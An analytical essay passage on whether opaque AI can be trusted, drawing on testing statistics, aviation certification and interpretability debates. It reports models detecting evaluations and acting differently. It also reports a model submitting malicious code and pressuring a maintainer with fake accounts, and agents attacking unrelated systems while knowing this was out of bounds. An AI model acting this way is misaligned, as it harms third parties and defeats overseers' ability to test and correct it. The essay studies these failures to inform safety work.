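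Under London's strict conditions, regulators would limit each system to the specific tasks on which someone has tested it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would try it on data from varied settings, compare it with current practice in trials that measure what happens to patients, and keep checking it afterwards. Scherer (2017), in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, had already compared opaque software to poorly understood drugs. Edward Jenner, for example, vaccinated people against smallpox in the 1790s, about a century before anyone discovered viruses. Scherer argued that society accepts such drugs because companies must test them thoroughly before selling them, and he expected courts to demand the same of opaque software.

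The comparison works well for a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. It has one task, its errors are fairly easy to count, and doctors can compare its results with a specialist's. A general-purpose language model is much less like a drug because its uses are open-ended. Its developer may also change it several times a year, whereas lithium is the same in the clinic as it was in the trial. A commenter on *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that a drug endangers only the people who take it, so we can limit the harm before we understand the mechanism. We might not be able to do that with an AI system cleverer than its overseers.

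### Whether machines face a higher standard than people

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics of opaque software hold it to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Nobody can inspect a judge's brain, and a recruiter who turns down a candidate may sincerely give a reason that had little to do with the decision. Like Kroll, Zerilli and colleagues would ask software for the everyday kind of reasons we accept from people, not for an account of its inner architecture.

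Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the double standard argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI. Hill rejects the argument because he thinks critics worry about the kind of opacity, not the amount. A network may be opaque in a very different way from a person. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard and describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet the higher standard.

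Hill's reply matters a good deal for testing. A medical school can license a doctor after a few hundred exam questions because examiners already know a lot about people. Someone who can diagnose pneumonia from a chart can usually still do so when the chart is in a different typeface. Examiners have no such background knowledge about a neural network, so they can infer less from the same exam result. Copies of a model will also all make the same mistakes, whereas a hospital's doctors make different ones and may catch each other's.

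Still, Zerilli and colleagues are right that opacity alone cannot disqualify a decision-maker, since human reasoning is also opaque and we let people serve on juries. If a neural network needs more testing than a doctor does, we can ask how much more it needs.

### How much a clean record proves

The answer takes a few lines of mathematics. Suppose that a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

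P(no failures in T hours) = e^(−λT).

Engineers who run the system for T hours and see no failures cannot conclude that λ is zero. They can rule out any rate so high that a clean run would have been a fluke. At 95% confidence, this means ruling out every λ that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance. The limit is where

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and therefore λ ≤ 3/T.

Testing can establish modest levels of reliability. Three hundred tests without a failure are enough to show that a system fails less than about 1% of the time. Similarly, if none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial has a certain side effect, the trial shows that it occurs in at most about one patient in a thousand. That could still be many people once millions take the drug, so regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve it.

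Aviation regulators require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they usually take to mean no more than one in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure (T = 3/10⁻⁹). That would take one aircraft, flying day and night, about 340,000 years, or a thousand aircraft about 340 years. If one of them failed during the test, the required total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

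In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no statistical method removes the need for impossibly long tests. One popular method extrapolated from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. But nobody can confirm that the trend continues down to one failure in a billion hours without observing the software for a comparable time. Another method was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and have the versions vote on the output. If three versions fail independently, once in a thousand hours each, all three will rarely fail together. But experiments had shown that separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and proving that the versions are independent enough would also take an impossible amount of testing.

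Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an engineer initially considers every failure rate equally plausible, and a program then runs for T hours without failing, the probability that it will survive another t hours is T/(T + t). A program that has run without failure for a year therefore has about an even chance of doing so for another. An engineer can be more confident only by using other knowledge, such as how the program was designed or how similar programs have behaved, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such knowledge could close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

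The same rule applies to a language model if we count uses instead of hours. Suppose a developer runs a million tests for some serious failure, such as giving instructions for a poison, and finds none. The true rate could still be three in a million. If people use the model, say, a billion times a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one a day, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure.

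That is far more feasible than flying for 340,000 years, because a developer can run many thousands of tests at once. Judging which of the three billion answers are failures is harder. People cannot read them all, so the developer would have to use another model to grade them, and would need to know how often that model is wrong.

### When tests differ from use

Software does not wear out like an engine part, so the randomness in the calculation comes from which inputs arrive. The limit of 3/T therefore holds only if the test inputs are a fair sample of the inputs the system will receive in use.

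Engineers can often apply the result of a physical test a little beyond the cases they tried. If a beam holds ten tonnes, for example, it will hold nine. They can't do this with software, because a tiny change in the input may send the program down a different path. The philosophers John Symons and Jack Horner, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes at length, conclude that ordinary statistics cannot characterise the errors in software and that only testing every path would do, which is hopeless. A program with a hundred independent either/or branches has about 10³⁰ paths, which would take some 40 trillion years to test at a billion tests a second. Symons and Horner go a little too far, though. If testers draw inputs at random from those the system will meet, the rule of three holds however irregular the program is inside. But they do show that the result is no evidence about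 how the program will handle inputs from anywhere else.

Even in aviation, people disagree about which tests resemble real use. Before a new jet engine enters service, engineers fire dead birds into it while it runs. John Downer, a sociologist who studies how experts come to trust dangerous technologies, describes long arguments over the number, size and speed of the birds, which can decide whether an engine passes.

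A great advantage of a bird test is that the engine cannot detect it, whereas language models sometimes recognise a test. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, reports that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, and adds that access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve the problem.

The UK AI Security Institute ran into this difficulty in 2026. During a cybersecurity test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario with other models and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may be safer, or they may be better at spotting a test,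 and counting attacks does not show which.

If a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does, then a million tests without a failure include only 100,000 that reveal anything about its behaviour in ordinary use. The limit on its failure rate rises from three in a million to thirty in a million, which at a billion uses a day means up to 30,000 failures daily. A developer could correct for this if it knew how many tests the model had recognised, but a model can recognise a test without its output showing that it has.

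### Generalisation bounds

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published draft guidance for companies that want to use neural networks in aircraft, for instance to help a pilot land by interpreting images of the runway. The guidance covers networks that assist people or work alongside them, and at first only those that learn from labelled examples. Among other things, EASA wants applicants to supply a *generalisation bound*, a mathematical limit on how much worse a network can perform on new data than on the data it learned from.

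The simplest such bound shows both the appeal and the trouble. Suppose that training selects one network from a family of N possible networks, using n examples drawn at random from the conditions of use. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The formula includes ln N because having more candidate networks makes it more likely that training will produce one that fits the examples by luck. More examples make this less likely, so n is in the denominator. A reliabilist would like this guarantee because nobody has to understand the network to use the formula.

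If a network has ten million weights, which is small by current standards, and each weight is a 32-bit number, there are 2 to the power of 320 million possible networks, so ln N is about 222 million. With a million training examples and δ at 5%, the square root comes to about 10.5. The formula then guarantees only that the network's true error rate is no more than 1,050 percentage points above its training error rate, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point would take about a trillion examples.

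Mathematicians have derived much tighter bounds than this one, but EASA found that the available bounds are still too loose to be useful for large networks. In practice, these networks do far better on new data than the formula guarantees. Something about how they learn must explain this, and a bound that counts every possible network does not account for it.

A developer can avoid the problem by testing the network on data held out from training. The network is fixed before the test, so its size no longer matters. But the rule of three then applies again, so the developer needs an enormous number of tests without a failure, and the test data must resemble what the network will encounter in use.

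### How airliners became reliable

Airliners suffer roughly one fatal accident in every few million flights, a level of safety that nobody could have demonstrated by testing them beforehand. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer argues that this safety does not come from where the official account says it does, which is the tests and calculations regulators use to establish an aircraft's safety before it carries passengers.

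According to Downer, airliners became reliable in service. Manufacturers changed the basic design only slowly over decades. When an aircraft crashed or nearly crashed, investigators worked out why, and the industry corrected the fault across the fleet. Modern jets crash far less often than early ones did. Because each new model resembles the last, its makers can learn from earlier failures, and its passengers can take some comfort from the record of its predecessors.

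The world's airliners together fly tens of millions of hours a year, so they take decades to accumulate three billion hours. Nobody could collect that much evidence about a single new type. It exists only for the whole family of similar designs, and it applies to a new aircraft only to the extent that the aircraft belongs to that family.

Concorde flew too little to prove its reliability. It carried passengers from 1976 to 2000 without a fatal accident, but its small fleet made fewer than 100,000 flights. Even a perfect record over that many flights could show only that it crashed less than about once in 33,000 flights. In July 2000 a Concorde caught fire on take-off from Paris and crashed, killing 113 people. That one accident took Concorde's safety record from one of the best of any airliner to one of the worst.

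Apart from MCAS, the 737 MAX was much like earlier 737s. Regulators certified it under the one-in-a-billion rule, but that rule did not apply to the MCAS failure that destroyed two aircraft within two years of the type's entry into service. Boeing had not classed a mistaken activation of MCAS as catastrophic, because it assumed that the pilots would respond in time.

Downer's history gives reliabilism only limited support. It shows that people can come to trust a complicated machine because of its record, and Durán and Formanek do include past successes and failures among their grounds. But airliners achieved their record through a process in which engineers could usually find the cause of a failure and remove it. When a language model gives a dangerous answer, its developer can train it not to give that answer, but often cannot tell whether it would still give a similar one. AI developers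 also replace their models within months, and the new model may differ from the old in ways that nobody has listed, so the old model's success is weaker evidence that the new one is reliable.

### What a reliabilist can reply

The best reply is that those papers on testing, published in 1993 by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini, were about ordinary programs, in which a person had written every line. Engineers understood this software and still could not show that it would fail less than once in a billion hours. Boeing's engineers could also have explained every rule in MCAS, the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. If understanding software does not assure its reliability either, it seems unfair to fault neural networks for lacking that assurance.

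A reliabilist can then accept a higher failure rate, because few uses of software need a rate as low as one in a billion, and designers can often build a system so that no single part needs it. If a simple, well-understood device prevents a network from steering an aircraft outside safe limits, the network can occasionally be wrong without killing anyone, and testing can establish a failure rate of one in ten thousand. This approach is much the same as London's advice to use a system only for tasks on which someone has measured its performance, and it works wherever designers can specify the safe limits in advance.

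Use can also supply the evidence that testing cannot. A model with a billion uses a day would pass the three-billion mark in three days. A developer could release it first to a few people for low-stakes work, count the failures, and widen its use as the record grew. Real use would also expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, as long as somebody noticed the failures.

The argument from reliability is strong when failures are visible and tolerable. If a model mistranslates a menu, someone will complain and no great harm follows. But a subtle bias in thousands of loan decisions may never be noticed, because each applicant sees only one decision. Other failures, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, are so harmful that even one is too many, so we can't rely on experience to learn how often they happen.

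The argument that understanding failed too is also weaker than it looks. Engineers could not put a number on the reliability of MCAS, but one of them knew enough about the system to see what might go wrong and ask about its single sensor. Testers who don't know how a system works will find a fatal fault only if their sample happens to include a case that triggers it.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

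Much of this disagreement is empirical. Before releasing a model, a developer could use its test results to publish an upper limit on the rate of each kind of serious failure, and outsiders could later compare those limits with the rates in use. If the limits held for model after model, including on tasks that nobody had thought to test, the reliabilist would have a strong case. If failure rates in use kept exceeding the limits, the tests would not be representative of actual use, and running more of the same tests would not help.

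An experiment could directly measure what understanding adds. Researchers would plant hidden faults in a set of networks and ask two groups of investigators to find them. Both groups could run tests, but only one could also study the networks' internal workings. A reliabilist should expect the groups to do about equally well, given the same time and money. If the group that studied the internal workings regularly found faults that the other missed, then a clean test record could not replace that understanding.

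The hardest fact to establish is whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or mix them in with real requests, but a model that behaves well may still have recognised the test. To rule that out, they would need a way to tell from the model's internal workings whether it had.

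## The view that builders must understand how their system works

A model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test gives the right output for the wrong reason, and much simpler systems can do the same. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network for reading chest x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from portable x-ray machines. Hospitals often use these machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, so the word helped the network guess who was sick. But the word does not describe the patient's lungs, and relying on it could fail at a hospital that labels its images differently.

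A result like this is an *artifact*, meaning that it comes from a fault in the system and not from the part of the world the system is used to study. Creel rejects Humphreys' advice to treat opaque computation as a black box. She wants to see inside, partly to catch artifacts and partly because she thinks scientists can't explain anything otherwise. For example, political scientists have a model that predicts that the party in power will be re-elected if the economy is strong. The correlation is fairly robust, but it doesn't explain an election until somebody shows how prosperity changes votes.

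Artifacts are most dangerous when nobody can check a result without a computer. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two standard software packages, and comparing the results led them to coding errors previously unknown to the field. Creel uses the case to show how long errors can survive in popular software. The case also gives some support to the reliabilists, because the cosmologists discovered the problem by comparing outputs, much as Durán and Formanek recommend. However, the cosmologists had to examine the code to identify the errors.

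### Creel's three forms of transparency

Creel distinguishes three things a person might know about a program. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the rule that turns inputs into outputs. An aircraft's control law, the rule by which its software moves the control surfaces, is functionally transparent to anyone who can state it. The 737 MAX pilots needed to know the rule MCAS followed, but they didn't need to see any code.

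*Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the rule. Suppose a social media company wants its feed to favour posts that people read to the end. If the ranking code uses a standard function that treats a missing measurement as zero, every new post will drop to the bottom before anyone has had time to read it. The rule is fine, and only someone who understands how the parts of the code work together will find the fault. Creel describes errors of this kind in scientific programming, where a built-in function accepts the data and returns a number but doesn't do the calculation the programmer expected.

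*Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the data and the hardware. Creel's example is a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. If a language model tells a customer the wrong refund policy, a record of the run would include the version of the model, the random draws that helped select each word, and all the text the model received, such as the company's hidden instructions and any documents that a search had added. An investigator might find that the model had accurately repeated an outdated document.

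A person can have any one of these without the others. A pilot who has read about MCAS knows the rule, but has never seen the code and can't tell from the rule that a sensor is faulty on today's flight. An engineer may know how all the parts of a feed's ranking code fit together and still be unable to state the overall rule it follows, because programmers have been patching it for years. (Creel discusses the same problem in climate models, where such patches are called "kludges".) The engineer also can't tell from the code's structure what it did with one user's data last night. An outsider who receives the full log of a language model's run can know the input, the output and which machine ran the model, without having seen the code or knowing any rule that the model learned.

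With a neural network, functional transparency is the hardest of the three to get, because nobody wrote the rule.

### Rudin's demand for readable models

Creel counts even a rough account of a system from the outside as progress. For example, a program called LIME examines how a diagnostic network responds to cases similar to a patient's and fits a simple formula to those responses. It then gives the doctor a short list of reasons for a diagnosis of flu, such as sneezing and a headache. Creel admits that the network never used that formula, but the list might still reveal something odd, such as the network treating toe injuries as a sign of short sight.

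Rudin thinks such accounts are dangerous when a decision can ruin someone's life. If an account matched the network in every case, people could use it instead of the network. Since it doesn't, it must sometimes be wrong, and a doctor or judge can't tell whether it is wrong about the case in front of them. Even a close match doesn't show that the network reached its results in the same way. In her example, ProPublica fitted a formula to COMPAS risk scores and, because the formula included race, accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the formula could fit well even if COMPAS never used race. Her objection doesn't affect the difference in error rates between racial groups, which ProPublica found separately by counting COMPAS's errors.

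She would prefer courts, hospitals and banks to use models that people can read in the first place. What counts as readable depends on the subject. A readable model might be a short list of rules, or a points system like the ones doctors add up at a bedside.

Readable models also make ordinary mistakes easier to avoid. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks get 1% of them wrong, a form has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one mistake. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing.

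### Whether readable models are as accurate

Many people assume that a model must lose accuracy to become readable. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for tabular data, which comes in a table with a row for each person and meaningful columns such as age or income. Her best-known evidence is a model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
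- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This looks like something a police officer might have made up, but a program called CORELS found it by searching for the list of rules that minimises

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules.

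The constant λ sets the penalty for each added rule. If it is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when that reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County in Florida, the three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

That result is less relevant to neural networks than it seems, because it compares two simple models. Experts designed COMPAS, which is not a trained network, and Rudin believes that people could understand it if its owner published it. The comparison is still good evidence that courts gained nothing from the secrecy.

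A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is better evidence. FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted who would default on credit, and then to explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted a readable model instead and won a prize for it, and she reports that the readable models performed as well as the black boxes. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, no algorithm beat another by more than 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more from reading its models, which exposed mistakes in the data that it could then correct.

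Rudin offers a reason to expect more cases like these. When data are limited, many different models may fit them almost equally well. She argues that if this collection, which she calls the *Rashomon set*, is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can understand. The argument is persuasive for a few thousand loan records but weaker for large datasets with intricate patterns, because fewer models will fit those well and the simple ones may be the first to fail.

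She wrote in 2018 that she had never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also doubts that any exist. A few successes on tabular data cannot show that no high-stakes problem needs one, but they are enough to put the burden of proof on a bank that says it needs a neural network to score loans.

### Tasks that need large networks

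Nobody has found a short list of rules that can translate a contract or summarise a patient's medical history. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, helps to explain why by asking which changes would make opaque a model that everyone considers clear, such as a small decision tree. Size does, while curved functions and continuous numbers alone do not. A tree with a million questions is hard to follow even though each question is as simple as those in a tree with three.

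A tree that large cannot always be pruned, because some problems have no small solution. Søgaard gives the example of a program that decides whether a film review is favourable. In a 50-word review, it may have to weigh four positive words against two negative ones, which a person can follow. As reviews get longer, the number of words that matter grows until nobody can keep them all in mind. Rudin herself cites research that people can handle only about seven items at once.

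Her answer for images is a type of network, built by her group, that identifies a bird by comparing parts of a photograph, such as the throat, with parts of training photographs. A user can see which parts the network matched, and these networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. But the earlier layers still determine what counts as a similar throat, and those layers are just as hard to interpret as before.

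Rudin suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. The rule would be sensible for bail and credit but would hardly affect large language models, because for most of what they do there is no readable model to compare them with. Anyone who wants builders to understand large language models has to ask for research into the networks themselves, or ask the builders to wait until they understand the models.

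### The safety argument

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei says that developers do not understand their own creations, and he wants interpretability research for reasons of safety. Training adjusts a model according to its outputs, so a model that is honest could score the same as one that is honest only when it expects someone to check. A builder who sees only the outputs could not tell them apart. Amodei compares questioning a model about its intentions to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them.

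He makes a similar point about misuse. Developers try to stop their models from helping to make weapons, but users find phrasings that get past the safeguards, and developers can discover these only by trying them. If developers could see what information a model contains and what makes it refuse a request, they might be able to block all such phrasings at once.

Amodei hoped for something like a medical scan that would reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei warned against training models directly on scan results, because a model might then learn to pass the scan while keeping the fault.

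Anthropic had already tried something close to the experiment on hidden faults proposed above. One team deliberately gave a model a bad tendency, and several other teams tried to find out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools. This is encouraging, although they might have succeeded without the tools.

Amodei has since changed his mind about slowing down. In 2025 he doubted that even companies in democratic countries could slow AI development for safety, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train "with your toe". He also saw no compelling evidence yet that AI systems would be dangerous by themselves, and thought such evidence would most likely come from interpretability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. By then, AI had begun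 to advance much faster, and a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

The evidence that alarmed Amodei came mostly from what the agents did and wrote. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the reasoning of one agent, which recognised that the attack was out of bounds but went on, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Investigators could read this reasoning directly. In this case, the warning that Amodei had expected from interpretability came from outward behaviour, which he had called unreliable.

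Investigators may not be able to rely on a model's written reasoning next time. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. The agents in the OpenAI incident also made no effort to hide their reasons from anyone who read the text. If a model left its reasons out of the text, investigators would have much less to read and would have to examine the model's internal workings.

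### Whether partial understanding is enough

According to the same update from Anthropic's team, its main aim for years was to break networks down into parts and describe how these produce behaviour. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as catching misconduct that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had already announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Two of the groups that tried hardest to understand networks completely have turned to more modest goals, so perhaps builders don't need complete understanding.

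Creel could easily accept this, because she never asks for complete transparency and thinks people should work out which form of it their task requires. An investigator trying to discover whether a model relied on an outdated document needs the record of one run but no theory of the network. Amodei also writes that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", since every advance makes it easier to diagnose problems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on several things, including the ability to look inside it, how carefully the developer trains it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

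Finding a fault takes much less understanding than showing that there isn't one. By 2025, Anthropic had identified over 30 million concepts in one of its models, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, researchers who searched all the known concepts for signs of deceit and found none would have covered about 3% of the model's concepts at best. Those might include all the concepts relevant to deceit, but the researchers couldn't know that, so they couldn't promise the public that the model was honest.

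Partial understanding is therefore enough to answer only some questions. Researchers might learn to tell whether a model has recognised a test without understanding most of the network, because that question is fairly narrow. Whether the model has any dangerous tendency is a far broader question. Lindsey does not consider the current tools reliable enough to be the main defence, so for now builders who use them still have to rely heavily on testing.

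### What understanding might cost

The other objection, from London, is that preferring models we understand can kill people. Suppose 5,000 of the people a hospital system screens have a certain cancer. If an opaque network finds 95% of the cancers and a readable model finds 93%, choosing the readable model means missing 100 more.

Rudin first replies that the accuracy gap often doesn't exist, and that people assume it does because nobody tried to build a good readable model. She suggests that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate the readable alternatives are, so that a hospital can see how much accuracy it would give up by choosing one.

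Her x-ray example supplies a second reply. If a network relies on the word "portable", part of its score comes from an artifact, and it will lose that part at a hospital with different equipment. The 95% might be 90% in the places where the hospital plans to use it. London would point out that careful trials in several hospitals could also reveal the drop, but a doctor who could read the model would know the reason before any patient was at risk.

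Creel adds that doctors often decline to use diagnostic software that gives no reasons, even when it has been shown to reduce errors. Patients don't benefit from an accurate network if their doctors won't use it. This reply is weaker than the others because the doctors may be wrong to decline, and better training might correct that.

If a gap remains after this, the objection succeeds for that case, and even Rudin's proposed law would allow the hospital to use the network.

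The main drawback of requiring builders to understand general-purpose models is delay. Amodei feels this strongly. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a great many people will die because of each year of delay.

He wants to slow down anyway. He thinks an extra year or two of work on safety could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and that a more capable group of agents, behaving as OpenAI's did, could have caused a catastrophe. He would not halt the training of new models, and he expects progress would still seem fast. A pause made little sense to him in 2023, because the models then were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn more from today's models,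 so he believes they could now use the time. It is hard to predict how much they would learn in a year or two, and the two interpretability teams' change of direction is a reason not to assume that they would fully understand how the models work.

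## Whether a neural network is more opaque to its builders than an aircraft

No single engineer understands a whole airliner, but its manufacturer can say why almost any part of the flight software is there, because regulators expect the people who write it to keep records that let others trace those reasons. Whether a neural network is more opaque to its builders depends on how well these records work for aircraft, and on whether anyone could produce similar ones for a network.

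### How builders keep flight software readable

Most manufacturers follow DO-178C, a standard that the American aviation body RTCA published in 2011. It grades software by the worst that could happen if it failed, from level A, where failure could destroy the aircraft, to level E, where it would not affect safety. At more serious levels, developers must do more checks, and people who didn't write the software must do more of them.

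Developers write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and break these down into low-level requirements, detailed enough that a programmer can write the code from them without further information. Reviewers compare each layer with the one above. The developers also keep records that link every requirement to the code that meets it and the tests that check it, a practice called *traceability*. The links work in both directions, so an engineer can look up the requirement that explains a line of code. When a low-level requirement comes from a design decision and not from anything above it, the developers have to report it to the people who analyse the safety of the whole aircraft.

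Suppose one high-level requirement says that a warning must sound when the landing gear is not locked down and the aircraft is either below 500 feet or has its flaps set for landing. The low-level requirement names the variables, and the programmer writes:

gear_warning = not gear_locked and (height_ft < 500 or flaps_landing)

Testers work from the requirement and not from the code, so that they don't copy the programmer's mistakes. They might run these four tests:

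| Test | Gear locked down | Below 500 feet | Flaps set for landing | Warning expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | No | No | No |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the gear, and the result changes, which shows that the gear makes a difference by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for height, and tests 3 and 4 for the flaps. At level A, DO-178C requires this kind of evidence, called *modified condition/decision coverage*, for every condition in every decision the code makes. A decision with n separate conditions has 2ⁿ possible combinations but can need as few as n + 1 tests, so ten conditions can mean 11 tests instead of 1,024. The rules are looser at lower levels. At level C, for example, the tests only have to run every statement once.

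Measuring coverage can also reveal code that nobody asked for. If the programmer had left in an extra condition that silences the warning when a maintenance switch is on, all four tests would still pass, because none of them turns the switch on. But the coverage report would show that the switch had never changed a result. Somebody would then have to find a requirement for the extra condition, write one, or delete the code.

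Traceability shows that the code meets its requirements, but it can't show that those requirements are wise or complete. MCAS, the software behind the two 737 MAX crashes, worked as specified.

### The A320 fault of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the investigation record that NTSB Reports (2025) republishes. The crew diverted to Tampa.

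The data recorder pointed to one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which control surfaces on the tail and wings. JetBlue replaced it, and the aircraft passed its tests, according to the airline's report to the FAA, which AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* reproduces. The replacement could have been enough if a part had simply worn out. But Thales, the French company that makes the ELACs, also examined them in front of NTSB investigators, while Airbus reviewed the design of the A320's flight controls and found a possible problem in the ELAC software.

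On 28 November, 29 days after the flight, Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) told airlines that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In a public statement the same day, Airbus (2025) said that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A single particle can do this by flipping a bit in a computer's memory. L104 was a recent update, and FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reported that Airbus had designed it to protect against loss of control in flight.

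EASA, the European regulator, ordered airlines to replace or modify every affected computer before the aircraft's next flight, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. The approved remedy was an earlier software version, L103+. Operators of some 6,000 aircraft rushed to comply over a weekend, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). That was about half of the world's A320-family aircraft. Industry sources told RNZ (2025) that about two-thirds of the affected aircraft needed only a short stop to restore the previous software. By 1 December, fewer than 100 were still grounded, according to SIDC's *Single event upset*.

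Going back to an earlier version requires little understanding, and the developer of a language model can also restore last month's model if this month's has problems. Airbus showed more understanding when it identified a disaster that had not happened. The JetBlue flight lost 100 feet and its autopilot stayed on throughout, yet Airbus warned that in the worst case the same weakness could move the elevator far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. To reach that conclusion from one mild incident, engineers need to know how the computer's output reaches the elevator, how far the elevator can travel, and how much load the airframe can bear.

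Even so, nobody has publicly explained exactly what went wrong. The NTSB calls the software design a "possible contributing factor" and describes the investigation as ongoing. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (May 2026), Dewi Daniels, one of the engineers who wrote DO-178C, concludes that outsiders can only guess at the cause. Flipped bits are a familiar danger, and aircraft designers guard against them mainly by having several channels do the same calculation and outvote any channel that disagrees. As a further defence, Daniels's team on the Airbus A380 landing gear stored three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted, so that the software could detect and restore a corrupted copy. He suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not check and that the software did too little to protect its data.

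If Daniels is right, somebody failed to write a requirement for that protection or wrote one that was too weak. Tracing code back to requirements can't reveal a missing requirement. EASA's *PAD 26-050* (2026) proposes letting airlines install later approved versions as well as L103+, but it still describes an ELAC malfunction only as a possible contributing factor.

### Opacity without learning

Flight software is unusually orderly. In 2010 the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg described large climate models, which are much messier. Over decades, programmers patch such a model with *kludges* until the parts that simulate the atmosphere, the ocean and the ice depend on one another's quirks. If the simulated Arctic is too warm, scientists may be unable to say which part is causing the error. An error in the clouds may cancel out an error in the ocean, so that correcting one makes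 the whole model worse. The model's builders can't always explain its results, even though people wrote every line of its code.

DO-178C discourages kludges because it requires every line of code to trace to a requirement. But even orderly software can take many specialists to explain. The NTSB brought in the French and German accident investigators to help investigate a few seconds of unwanted movement on the JetBlue flight. Airbus, Thales and Northrop Grumman LITEF, a German equipment maker, served as technical advisers. Probably nobody in that group could have explained every component involved.

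The philosopher Eric Schliesser extends the point to organisations in a post on Crooked Timber. Drawing on Rousseau, he writes that rulers set up bureaucracies because they can't be everywhere at once. The bureaucracies then become opaque themselves, and governments respond with auditors, specialists and courts. On this view, language models intensify an old problem of government rather than create a new one. Søgaard goes further than Zerilli and colleagues and thinks people are more opaque than networks, because an engineer could in theory print out every calculation a network makes, but nobody can do that for a doctor's reasoning.

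A reader of Schliesser's post replied that a ruler can send an auditor to find out why the bureaucracy did something. The auditor may meet liars and people with poor memories, but there is an answer to find. The reader argued that, as far as anyone knows, no auditor could do the same for a language model. Schliesser was sympathetic but did not rule out that future methods might make such models easier to audit.

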